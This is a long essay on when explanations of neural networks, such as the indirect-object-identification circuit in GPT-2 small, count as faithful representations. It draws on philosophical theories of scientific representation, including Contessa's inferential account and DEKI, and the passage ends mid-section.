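# What makes an explanation of a neural network a faithful representation of it

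## Circuits, features and the claims made with them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Its developers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, and they usually do not know those steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them from the trained network. Its explanations include diagrams of the parts that perform a task, labels for patterns of internal activity, and algorithms described in plain words. Somewhat like a map of a town, such an explanation represents a particular network and entitles a reader to draw conclusions about it. The explanation is faithful, within a stated range of inputs, to the degree that those conclusions are true.

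Researchers in the field describe their purpose in similar terms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

### The working parts

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, each token position has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer in turn reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" from one position with "keys" from earlier positions, then copies over "values"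 computed from the information at the positions that match well. MLPs, the other main components, transform information within a single position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

Single neurons are awkward units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions (or sometimes units) in the activations that they take to represent a property of the input or output. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which works as long as few are active at once. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations, with some loss, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing some of GPT-4's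 activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features degraded its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers claim performs a given task. Its nodes may be heads, neurons or features. The evidence for circuits comes mostly from intervening on the network. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what depends on it. When the value comes from another input, the method is called activation patching. For example, researchers might run the network on a prompt about the capital of France, insert an activation recorded on the same prompt about Italy, and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Patching finds the components that carry the difference between the two prompts, but not those that carry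 only what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit explanation of a language model describes how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated examples of it from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object (Mary) minus that of the subject (John). Over 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and the network ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

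They claim that the network does this by an algorithm of three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit that carries it out consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Head group | Heads | Role in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" onto the token just after its first occurrence |
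| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record that the name is a repeat, and where the first one stood |
| Induction | 4 | Reach the same result by another route, attending from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last position, read the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
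| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the network's confidence |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. For each sentence they made a counterpart with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated and no answer stood out. Then they ran the network on the original sentence, but replaced one head's activation with its activation on the counterpart along the direct path to one chosen receiver, keeping the other heads frozen. They call this path patching, and a fall in the logit difference means the path mattered. When the receiver was the output, three late heads (the name movers) stood out as helping and two as hurting. When the receiver was the name movers' queries, they found the four S-inhibition heads, and one step further back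 they found the duplicate token and induction heads.

Wang and colleagues needed other evidence to establish what each head does. The name movers put on average 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When one of them was made to attend fully to any name, that name was among its five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads were harder to interpret, since they might be passing on *which* name to avoid or *where* in the sentence it stood. Wang and colleagues therefore patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, in which one signal was intact and the other scrambled or reversed. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more. With each signal coded 1 when intact and −1 when reversed (0 for a scrambled name), the logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name. When both were reversed,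 the network preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" when both were intact. The three-step algorithm leaves out the fact that the network mostly avoids a place in the sentence, and only secondarily a name.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They guess that these backups arise from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favors spare capacity.

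They tested the circuit as a whole by running it alone, with every head outside it held at its average activation over the three-name sentences. They used the average instead of zero because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average. *F*(*C*) is the mean logit difference when only the circuit *C* runs, and *F*(*M*) is the mean logit difference of the full network *M*. They then set three criteria.

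They call a circuit faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the network's logit difference. A faithfulness score of this kind doesn't show that an explanation is faithful in the sense above, because a circuit can reproduce the output even if every statement about what its heads do is false.

Completeness requires a circuit *C* and the full network *M* to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. For every subset *K* of the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and needs only one. Either circuit alone would get a perfect faithfulness score, but an explanation that names only one misses half the mechanism. Removing the whole named circuit reveals the omission, because the network can still use the other one. Testing every subset of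 26 heads is impractical, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a whole group at a time, but failed when they used a search to pick the most damaging combinations.

Minimality requires that, for each head *v*, there is some set *K* such that removing *v* changes the result when *K* is already gone. Every head passed, though for some the change was only slightly more than 1% of the original logit difference.

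GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the study is four years old, but the circuit remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to the same task and gives four reasons for choosing it: the answer is one token, the network gets some prompts right and others wrong, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work on the circuit is available for comparison.

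### What the explanation claims

"GPT-2 small does IOI with this circuit" packs several claims together, and they can come apart.

One claim is about which parts of the network matter. Ablation tests this directly, but the claim is narrower than it looks, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running when they tested the circuit. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the network preferred the wrong name. The evidence therefore supports only a claim about which attention heads matter when the rest of the network is working.

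Another claim is about what each part does, and it could be wrong even if the list of heads is right. Researchers had defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences, where they predict that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. In the IOI circuit, their output acts as a pointer to the subject's earlier position, but Wang and colleagues did not establish how that works. They also list checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they had no time to make. The amount of evidence therefore varies across the table's seven rows, and is greatest for the name movers.

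The last claim is about what the network will do on other inputs. As worded, the three-step algorithm covers any sentence with two names, one of which repeats, but the experiments covered 15 templates. The algorithm also fails when both names repeat, because step two discards both and leaves nothing to output, while the network will still produce an output.

Explanations by features have the same structure. A researcher who labels a direction "Golden Gate Bridge" implicitly claims that the direction is a real unit of the network's computation, that it represents the bridge rather than, say, San Francisco or suspension bridges, and that it will activate on new text about the bridge and not on other text. Sharkey and colleagues similarly divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its components and validating the descriptions. They complain that researchers have too often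 treated hypotheses from the second stage as conclusions.

### Three relations called representation

The word "representation" turns up all over this literature, for relations that have little to do with one another.

A whole network may represent something in the world. For example, a network trained on chest X-rays represents lung disease in the sense that its outputs track which patients have it.

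An activation in a network may represent a concept, in which case it is an internal representation. The position signal in the IOI circuit is an example, if Wang and colleagues are right. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for the thing inside the network that carries the information and for the property the information is about. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. In the bridge example, the direction in the activations is the vehicle and the bridge is the content. Here, "feature" always means the vehicle.

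Finally, an explanation represents a network. The diagram of 26 heads represents GPT-2 small, and faithfulness is a property of the diagram. An explanation may well include the other two relations, since "this head passes on the subject's position" is a statement about an internal representation. But whether that statement is true of the network doesn't depend on whether the network represents the world correctly, so a faithful explanation of a badly mistaken network will describe the mistake.

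Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a good explanation of a network that predicts well does not necessarily reveal how the phenomenon the network models works, however good the network and the explanation become. Scientists who train networks on data from biology or medicine often hope that it will. Researchers test a network's reliability by comparing its outputs with the phenomenon's outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither test examines the phenomenon's inner organisation, so the two results together cannot support a claim about it.

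Oh and Jin give three cases, each harder to resolve than the last. In the first, networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers that show which side of the image is left, and the explanations correctly showed this. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. Next, Oh and Jin suppose a misleading cue, such as the way staff position a patient, that accompanies the disease in every population anyone can test, so more testing will never expose it. In the last case there is no misleading cue. Two networks match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one is organised internally as the phenomenon is. Both are perfectly reliable and can have perfectly faithful explanations, but only one of those explanations describes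 the phenomenon, and a scientist holding either has the same evidence that it does.

According to Oh and Jin, researchers can't solve this problem by building causal knowledge into a network so that only the right kind of structure can emerge. The structure then comes from the researchers' assumption, and the same problem returns below the level of detail that the assumption fixes. They accept that a network and its explanation together can suggest hypotheses, given outside corroboration, and they don't object to relying on the network for prediction. Within those limits the argument seems right, and they explicitly extend it to circuits. A faithful account of the IOI circuit would explain how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary", but it would not by itself be evidence that people who read the sentence keep track of where "John" appeared.

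### Plausible and faithful

An explanation can also fail in a more ordinary way, by convincing its readers without being true of the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

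A well-written account of a circuit can contain errors that a reader would have no reason to suspect without having seen the original paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the IOI circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5 that is fluent, well organised and largely in agreement with the original study. In this account, however, the S-inhibition heads suppress the logit of the subject's name at the output, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the name movers' attention. The account also credits the circuit to Anthropic, though most of the study's authors worked at Redwood Research.

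Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue against testing faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. Anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its answers.

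They also rule out scoring explanations against the correct answers to the task, since an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as much as its successes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that the IOI circuit reproduces nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its wrong ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not think any explanation will be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it must differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They would rather researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and regions of the input space.

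## What makes one thing represent another

Jacovi and Goldberg ask how faithful an explanation is, a question that arises only if the explanation is about a particular network. Philosophers of science make the same distinction for scientific models. In their 2022 book *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg ask what makes a model represent its target, and separately what makes it represent the target accurately.

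Their main example is a shipbuilder who has to put a new engine into an old ocean liner, the SS *Monterey*. To find out how powerful the engine must be, the shipbuilder tows a small model of the liner through a tank, measures the resistance it meets, and works out what the full-sized ship would meet at sea. Now suppose the shipbuilder has no plans or measurements of the liner and tows an empty barrel instead. The barrel still represents the *Monterey*, but inaccurately. Its shape is wrong, so the results will be badly off, though they will still be results about the ship.

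A model made of equations can go wrong in the same way. To plan a film stunt in which a car jumps across a half-open drawbridge, Nguyen and Frigg imagine a sphere that leaves one inclined plane and lands on another in a vacuum. By Newton's laws, the sphere needs a speed of at least

*v* = √[*gl*(1 − cos *α*) / sin 2*α*]

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the bridge and *α* the angle of its raised halves. For a 60-metre bridge raised to 20°, that comes to about 27 km/h. If someone has misread the angle and it is really 40°, the sphere would need about 43 km/h, and a driver who trusts the lower figure will end up in the river. The faulty model was nevertheless a model of that bridge, because otherwise it could not have been wrong about it.

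### What an account has to explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised May 2026) sets several conditions that any theory of representation should meet, and Nguyen and Frigg use nearly the same ones. The most important is that people can learn about a target by studying its representation. Chris Swoyer named this surrogative reasoning in 1991, and a conclusion reached this way is a surrogative inference. The word "atom" also stands for atoms, but nobody can learn about atoms by examining the word.

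A theory must also allow for misrepresentation, so that the barrel counts as a bad representation of the ship rather than no representation. It must also explain why representation can go only one way. A photograph of an aeroplane wing represents the cracks in the wing, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph. Finally, a theory should account for models of things that don't exist, like the ether or a bridge that nobody ever builds, and for the many scientific models that are mathematical.

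Maps, portraits and weather charts support surrogative reasoning, as scientific models do, and several philosophers doubt that there is any deep difference between them and scientific models. Some therefore study the wider class of epistemic representations, which includes every representation that people can use to learn about a target.

Accuracy comes in degrees and depends on what the user wants to know. Nguyen and Frigg cite Thomas Kuhn's observation that navigators still use Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens. The model gives the positions of stars and planets in the sky accurately enough for navigation, but its explanation of those positions is wrong.

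### Stipulation

The simplest theory is that a model represents whatever its users decide it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this view to Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, who argued in 2006 that only mental representation needs a deep explanation. In their view, everything else represents by virtue of people's thoughts, and a decision is enough to make one thing represent another. In their example, the salt shaker on a dinner table represents Madagascar as soon as someone stipulates that it does.

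But looking at the salt shaker will not teach anyone about Madagascar. Its position to the right of the pepper mill might help, since Madagascar lies east of Mozambique, but only if someone has also decided that the pepper mill is Mozambique and that right means east, which goes beyond the original stipulation. Callender and Cohen answer that some representations are more useful than others, and that usefulness is a separate, practical matter. The encyclopedia reasonably replies that someone still needs to explain how the useful ones work. Quentin Ruyant has tried to do so while keeping Callender and Cohen's starting point. He replaces the single act of stipulation with a longer account of mental states, purposeful behaviour and the practices of a community.

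### Likeness and shared structure

The view that a model represents a target whenever the two are similar looks more promising, because it would explain surrogative reasoning. If the model has the same shape as the liner, whatever follows from the shape should be true of both. But the encyclopedia and Nguyen and Frigg each set out several objections to this view.

Nelson Goodman pointed out that if representation were just similarity, the liner would represent the model as much as the model represents the liner, and each would also represent itself. Similarity is also too common, since even a mug and a dog have something in common if both are in East London. An example of Hilary Putnam's suggests that requiring similarity in relevant respects isn't enough either. An ant crawling across a patch of sand happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill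 and doesn't intend to draw him, so according to Putnam the line does not represent him, however good the likeness. The similarity theory also rules out misrepresentation, because a barrel that lacks the liner's shape would not represent the liner at all.

Other philosophers explain representation by shared structure. A structure is a set of objects with relations among them, whatever the objects are and whatever the relations mean. Nguyen and Frigg compare a family of three (a grandfather, his daughter and her son) with three books of different lengths. The relation "is a descendant of" orders the people exactly as "has fewer pages than" orders the books, so the family and the books have the same structure. They are isomorphic, which means that each object in one can be paired with exactly one in the other, with none left over, so that a relation holds among some objects if and only if the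 corresponding relation holds among their partners. A scientist can use such a pairing to turn truths about a model into claims about its target. If mathematics is the study of structures, as some philosophers think, this also explains why scientists can apply it.

Isomorphism has most of the same problems as similarity. It also holds in both directions and relates everything to itself. It is rarer than similarity, but still far too common. An inverse-square law describes gravity, electrostatic attraction and the fading of light with distance, and a pendulum shares its mathematics with a type of electric circuit. If isomorphism were enough for representation, Bernhard Riemann would have discovered general relativity by studying curved spaces, long before Einstein used them. Requiring isomorphism would also mean that any mismatch stops a model from representing its target. Some structuralists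 therefore weaken the requirement, for example to partial isomorphism, which can leave open whether a relation holds. This helps with models that omit something, but it is less clear that it helps with models that distort.

Another problem is that an isomorphism relates one structure to another, but a population of rabbits is not a mathematical structure, so someone has to say which structure it has. Patrick Suppes suggested that models represent structures in the data, but ecologists presumably want to represent rabbits and not only records of them. If the structure is in the population itself, it seems to depend on how one describes the population, a worry related to one that Max Newman raised in 1928.

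Defenders of similarity and of isomorphism have responded by adding the model's user to their accounts. Ronald Giere says a scientist uses a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, by proposing that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. Bas van Fraassen likewise holds that nothing represents anything unless someone uses it or takes it that way. A proposal can be false, so misrepresentation becomes possible. Representation also gains a direction, because the shipbuilder proposes to learn about the liner from the model and not the reverse. The ant does not represent anything, because it makes no such proposal.

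But as the encyclopedia points out, the user's proposal alone then makes the model a representation. Likeness becomes a standard of accuracy, which the model meets if it has the likeness the user proposes. Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, separates theories about objective relations, such as similarity and isomorphism, from theories about what people do with a representation, such as interpreting it and drawing inferences. He describes the conflict between them as only apparent. That seems right if a theory of use explains what makes a model a representation and a theory of likeness explains what makes it a good one.

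Likeness may not be general enough even as a standard of accuracy. Some models in statistical mechanics contain infinitely many particles, and Newton's model of the solar system has a perfectly spherical Sun. Nguyen and Frigg add that scientists sometimes exploit a mismatch, and they count the ship model as an example. The shipbuilder has to use fluid mechanics to convert the small model's resistance into the liner's.

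### Starting from inference

Theories of likeness use a relation between model and target to explain why people can reason from one to the other, whereas inferential theories start from the reasoning itself.

R. I. G. Hughes's 1997 version has three parts, which he called denotation, demonstration and interpretation. In the shipbuilder's case, the model denotes, or stands for, the liner. Towing the model through the tank is the demonstration, which yields a result about the model. The shipbuilder then interprets this as a result about the liner. Hughes offered the three as activities to look for when examining a model, and did not claim that together they define representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds this unsatisfactory because Hughes says little about interpretation, the step in which the user applies the model's result to the target.

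Mauricio Suárez proposed a more explicit theory in 2004, in which *A* represents *B* only if *A*'s "representational force" points towards *B*, and *A* allows "competent and informed agents to draw specific inferences regarding *B*". Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, explain representational force as the capacity to lead such an agent to consider *B*. An inference is specific if nobody could have drawn it from an arbitrarily chosen sign for *B*, so a salt shaker that merely stands for Madagascar doesn't allow specific inferences about the island. In Suárez's 2024 wording, *A*'s representational force is *B*, and *A* has "specific inferential capacities towards *B*". This version doesn't mention agents, though it is hard to see what an inferential capacity would be if nobody could use it.

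Suárez's account allows for misrepresentation because the inferences need not have true conclusions. Representational force gives representation its direction. But Suárez offers only necessary conditions, and he argues that philosophers should not look for anything deeper behind them. He thinks representation is like truth as deflationary theories describe it. On those theories, calling a sentence true says little more than the sentence itself does, and there is no hidden property of truth to discover.

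In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* (2007), Gabriele Contessa objects that Suárez's account makes surrogative reasoning mysterious. He agrees that representation and inference go together but wants to know what enables a user to draw the inferences. Suárez had argued against deeper theories mainly by criticising similarity and isomorphism, and Contessa replies that the failure of two theories does not show that all others will fail. He also finds Suárez's position ambiguous. It could mean that there is nothing more to representation than the two conditions, or that there is always something more but it varies between models, with one relying on isomorphism and another on similarity.

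Khalifa and colleagues, whose own theory is close to Suárez's, make a related point. If every actual case of representation involves some relation between model and target, then perhaps those relations explain why the model represents the target, and Suárez's two conditions don't rule this out. Suárez can reply that there is nothing deeper to say about inference, but then, according to the encyclopedia, his theory depends entirely on his case for deflationism.

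### Valid inferences, sound inferences and faithfulness

Contessa argues that users can draw inferences from a model because they interpret it in terms of the target. In his example, a passenger can use a map of the London Underground to work out how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park because they take each named mark to be a station and each coloured line to be a train service. The Underground's logo also denotes the network, but nobody can work out the route from it.

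The user first picks out the relevant objects, properties and relations in the model and the target. The user then takes the model to denote the target, each relevant object in the model to denote exactly one object in the target, and each relevant property or relation in the model to denote one of the same type in the target. Everything the user has picked out in the target must have a counterpart in the model. Contessa holds that such an interpretation is both necessary and sufficient for epistemic representation. Actually drawing an inference is only a sign that the user has a representation. Someone who owns the map and never takes the train still has a representation of the train network, provided that they could use the map.

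He calls an inference from model to target valid if the interpretation permits it, whether or not its conclusion is true, and sound if it is valid and its conclusion is true of the target. ("Licensed" would be less misleading than "valid", since in logic a valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion.) He then defines a representation as completely faithful if all of its valid inferences are sound, partially faithful if some are, and completely unfaithful if none are. It misrepresents some aspect of the target if any valid inference is not sound.

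Contessa compares a current map of the Underground with one from the 1930s. A passenger with the old map will infer that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is now false because the Victoria line connects them. The old map is therefore only a partially faithful representation of today's network. It represents the 1930s network better than the new map does, so a map's faithfulness depends on which network it is taken to represent. The reader's knowledge also matters, because a passenger who knows that a missing line doesn't mean there is no train can still get around with the old map.

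A representation can be completely faithful without being complete. The new map doesn't show the inside of the stations or their true relative positions. Under the usual interpretation, it allows no conclusions about those things, so it isn't wrong about them. Suárez calls a representation "complete" only if it lets us infer every truth about its target, and Contessa doubts that any representation does.

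Contessa's definition also suits explanations of neural networks, but it can't rank two partially faithful representations. He says that faithfulness comes in degrees, but his definitions distinguish only whether all, some or none of the conclusions drawn from a representation are true. Counting true conclusions wouldn't show which of two maps is more faithful, because anyone can derive as many trivial ones as they like, and a missing line ruins some journeys but doesn't affect others. To compare the maps, one has to specify which inferences matter.

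Critics have attacked the interpretation account from two sides. One objection reported in the encyclopedia is that the account is too strict. If each object and property in the model must denote something in the target, then a model that includes something the target lacks seems to have no interpretation at all, so the account again has trouble explaining misrepresentation. According to the encyclopedia, this objection depends on a very strict reading of Contessa, and José Díez proposed a modified version of the account in 2020 that avoids it.

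Ducheyne (2012), in *Scientific Representations as Limiting Cases*, makes the opposite complaint, that the account is too weak to explain scientific representation. On this account, once the diners agree that the pepper mill is Mozambique and that right means east, they have an epistemic representation of part of the Indian Ocean. I think Contessa can accept this, because his theory treats faithfulness, not representation, as the achievement. Bolinska (2013), in *Epistemic representation, informativeness and the aim of faithful representation*, argues for a stricter condition, that a representation can give specific information about its target only if its user aims to represent the target faithfully.

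### When an inference is justified

An inference can be valid in Contessa's sense even if nobody should believe its conclusion, as with many inferences from the 1930s map. Khalifa and colleagues therefore require inferences to be justified. They claim that a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified surrogative consequences that answer questions about the target. The inferences take the form "according to the model, *P*; therefore *C*", where *C* is a claim about the target. *P* and *C* may be the same claim, as when a forecaster's model has a hurricane reaching New Orleans and the forecaster concludes that it will. Often they differ, as when an economist infers from a correlation between money supply and inflation in a model that a larger money supply will raise inflation.

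Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed independently:

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy*

These equations have solutions in which *x* and *y* rise and fall in turn, and one in which both stay constant, at *x* = *γ*/*δ* and *y* = *α*/*β*. The mathematics alone implies nothing about animals. Lotka and Volterra read *x* as the number of prey and *y* as the number of predators. On this reading, *α* is the growth rate of the prey, *βxy* the rate at which predators eat them, *δxy* the growth of the predator population, and *γ* the rate at which predators die or leave. More prey feed more predators, who eat the prey and then starve, and the cycle begins again.

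Khalifa and colleagues list five "entitlements" that scientists must secure before they may draw a conclusion about real animals. They call the whole structure the inference's "pedigree".

| Entitlement | What scientists must secure | Example: lynxes and rabbits in 19th-century Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The conclusions answer relevant questions about the target | The model lets prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, and ecologists must judge whether that matters to their question |
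| Characterisation | The parts of the model have an appropriate interpretation for the inquiry | Ecologists have good reason to read *αx* as the growth of the rabbit population |
| Measurement | Measurements of the target have reliably supplied the model's values | The Hudson's Bay Company's records of pelts are good enough to estimate the populations |
| Derivation | *P* follows from the model, given its interpretation and values | The equations really do produce the claimed cycle |
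| No defeaters | Nothing blocks the step from *P* to *C* | No fact that the model leaves out, such as an epidemic among the rabbits, spoils the conclusion |

The entitlements depend on one another. Ecologists can't decide how to measure *x* until they have at least partly settled what it stands for, and they can't judge an idealisation without knowing the question being asked. Khalifa and colleagues call all five entitlements necessary, but they allow that some conclusions need no measurement. For instance, ecologists can show that predators and prey can reach a stable balance without using any numbers. So measurement is perhaps better seen as necessary only for questions whose answers depend on the values.

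The inferences failed in the Canadian case. The company's records showed a ten-year cycle much like the one in the equations, but the predicted curves did not match the populations. The rabbit data even fitted the predator equation better than the prey equation.

Khalifa and colleagues say that a model represents its target poorly when it yields few undefeated conclusions that bear on the inquiry, and doesn't represent it at all when it yields none. They disagree with Contessa, who holds that a model with no true consequences would still be a representation, though a completely unfaithful one. They accept that the boundary between a bad representation and none is blurred, but Contessa's way of drawing it seems preferable for assessing faithfulness, because we need to be able to say that a model was about its target and wrong in every respect. Justification also differs from truth. A scientific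 community secures the five entitlements with the evidence it has, so it may be justified in a false conclusion, and someone with no justification may guess the truth.

The main criticism of the theory is what Khalifa and colleagues themselves call the smuggling objection. They aim to explain representation in terms of inference, so they cannot rely on representation to explain why an inference is justified. But characterisation appears to rely on it, because once ecologists agree to read *x* as the number of rabbits in Canada, *x* already seems to represent the rabbits.

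The first of their two replies is that characterisation connects a variable with a phrase, "the number of rabbits", and not with the rabbits. The phrase refers to rabbits, but that is linguistic representation, which every theory of models takes for granted. They concede that this doesn't prove their case, since an opponent could accept everything they say about justification and still regard it as a description of how scientists set up a relation of representation.

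Their second reply therefore explains what people do when they say that a model represents a target. They borrow the idea from Robert Brandom's philosophy of language. If Andrea says that what Hannah said is true, she endorses Hannah's claim without adding to it. In the same way, a scientist who says that a Lotka-Volterra model represents the lynxes and rabbits endorses a set of inferences and authorises others to draw them. We need no further relation between the equations and the animals to make sense of what the scientist says.

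According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sartori (2026) argues that the theory still has difficulty avoiding the objection. The reply about phrases does look weak, because if *x* goes with the phrase and the phrase refers to the rabbits, it is somewhat hard to deny that *x* stands for the rabbits too. But this dispute is about whether inference explains representation or representation explains inference, and the list of entitlements does not depend on the outcome. Khalifa and colleagues expect philosophers on both sides to accept the list.

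### DEKI and its key

Users of a model also need to know which of its features to attribute to the target. The stunt planner imagines the car as a sphere in a vacuum, but nobody should conclude that the car is round. Adam Toon's theory treats models as props in a game of make-believe. On his view, a model represents a target by prescribing that its users imagine certain things about the target, much as children in a forest may have a rule that tree stumps are bears. The encyclopedia's objection is that the theory doesn't specify which of the imagined things users should believe.

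Frigg and Nguyen designed their own theory for this problem, building on work by Goodman and Catherine Elgin about how one thing represents another *as* something, in the way that a caricature represents Churchill as a bulldog. Exemplification is an important notion in that work. A paint manufacturer's sample card exemplifies a colour because it has the colour and refers to it. The card is also rectangular, but it doesn't exemplify that shape, since nobody uses it to show the shape.

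The name DEKI stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. An example is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks that its makers built as a model of an economy. To turn plumbing into an economic model, they paired hydraulic properties with economic ones and fixed a scale, so that a litre of water corresponds to a certain sum of money. Frigg and Nguyen call this pairing an interpretation, but it differs from Contessa's, because it yields a model economy without yet linking it to any real one. For the machine to represent a real economy, four conditions must hold:

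1. The machine denotes that economy.
2. Given the pairing, it exemplifies certain economic properties.
3. It comes with a key, which associates those properties with the same or different properties that the real economy might have.
4. It imputes at least one of these properties to the real economy, whether or not the economy has it.

The pairing lets us read water as model money, and the key then translates facts about the model economy into claims about the real one. A key that allows for error might turn an exact fall in the machine's national income into the claim that the country's income would fall by roughly that amount. The key for a Tube map matches colours to particular lines. In the stunt example, the key might turn the sphere's minimum speed into a somewhat higher speed for the car, to allow for air resistance.

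A model can misrepresent its target because the imputation may be false. Denotation gives representation its direction, from model to target. A model of a bridge that nobody builds denotes nothing, but it can still exemplify stability or the lack of it. The key also explains idealisation better than likeness does. The vacuum in the stunt model is not an error if the key doesn't carry it over to the target. Judging how faithful a model is therefore requires knowing the key as well as the model and the target. The same printed Tube map would badly misrepresent London if its key transferred distances.

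The encyclopedia also reports an objection by Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, two of the three proponents of the five entitlements. They argue that DEKI cannot distinguish justified surrogative inferences from unjustified ones. This is correct about the four conditions, which require a key but don't require it to be a good one. A stunt planner who halves the sphere's speed to get the car's is using a bad key but still meets all four conditions.

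A defender could answer that the conditions only define what it takes to represent something, and that a theory that ruled out bad keys would also rule out some misrepresentations. Nguyen and Frigg describe their account as a skeleton whose conditions users must fill in for each case, drawing on the practices of a discipline. In the ship's case, the evidence for the key comes from fluid mechanics rather than philosophy. The reply works as a defence of DEKI, but it means that anyone who proposes a model must state the key and give reasons to trust it. The timing also matters, because modellers who may choose the key after seeing how the target behaves can make almost any model come out accurate.

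## The inferences an explanation licenses, and for whom

Wang and colleagues give the key to the IOI circuit in pieces, across their descriptions of its heads. With the pieces put together, a reader can work out which conclusions about GPT-2 small the circuit licenses, and then check which of them the evidence supports. The experimental results come from Wang and colleagues, and the philosophical tests come from Contessa and from Khalifa and colleagues, who developed them for maps and scientific models. Applying the tests to a circuit goes further than they did.

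Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, concludes that Suárez's account could not explain the representations inside brains and artificial networks. He separates intrinsic representations, which arise within a system and guide its behaviour, from imposed ones, which people build to reason about something. He thinks structural likeness is often indispensable for intrinsic representations, and cites recordings in which animals could no longer navigate once the stable relations among certain cells in their brains broke down. But a circuit diagram is an imposed representation, and Astobiza finds Suárez's account powerful for those, so his objection doesn't count against applying the account to circuit diagrams.

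### From the diagram to the network

Wang and colleagues specify the network they studied and label each head by its layer and its number within that layer. The label 9.9, for example, refers to one of the name movers, a particular block of weights in a file that anyone can download. An ecologist's *x* has no such direct link to the rabbits. If someone trained the same architecture again from different starting weights, head 9.9 of the new network would probably do something else, and the diagram would probably mislead anyone who applied it to that network.

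The other labels need more interpretation. "Name mover" describes a head's function, and an arrow between two heads means that the first head's output affects what the second attends to or copies.

The interpretation also has to specify what it means for a part to be missing from the diagram, which shows no MLPs. If it means that the part doesn't matter, the diagram implies that GPT-2 small could do the task without its later MLPs, which Wang and colleagues' own ablation shows to be false. If it means that the part is background that has to keep running, the diagram doesn't imply this.

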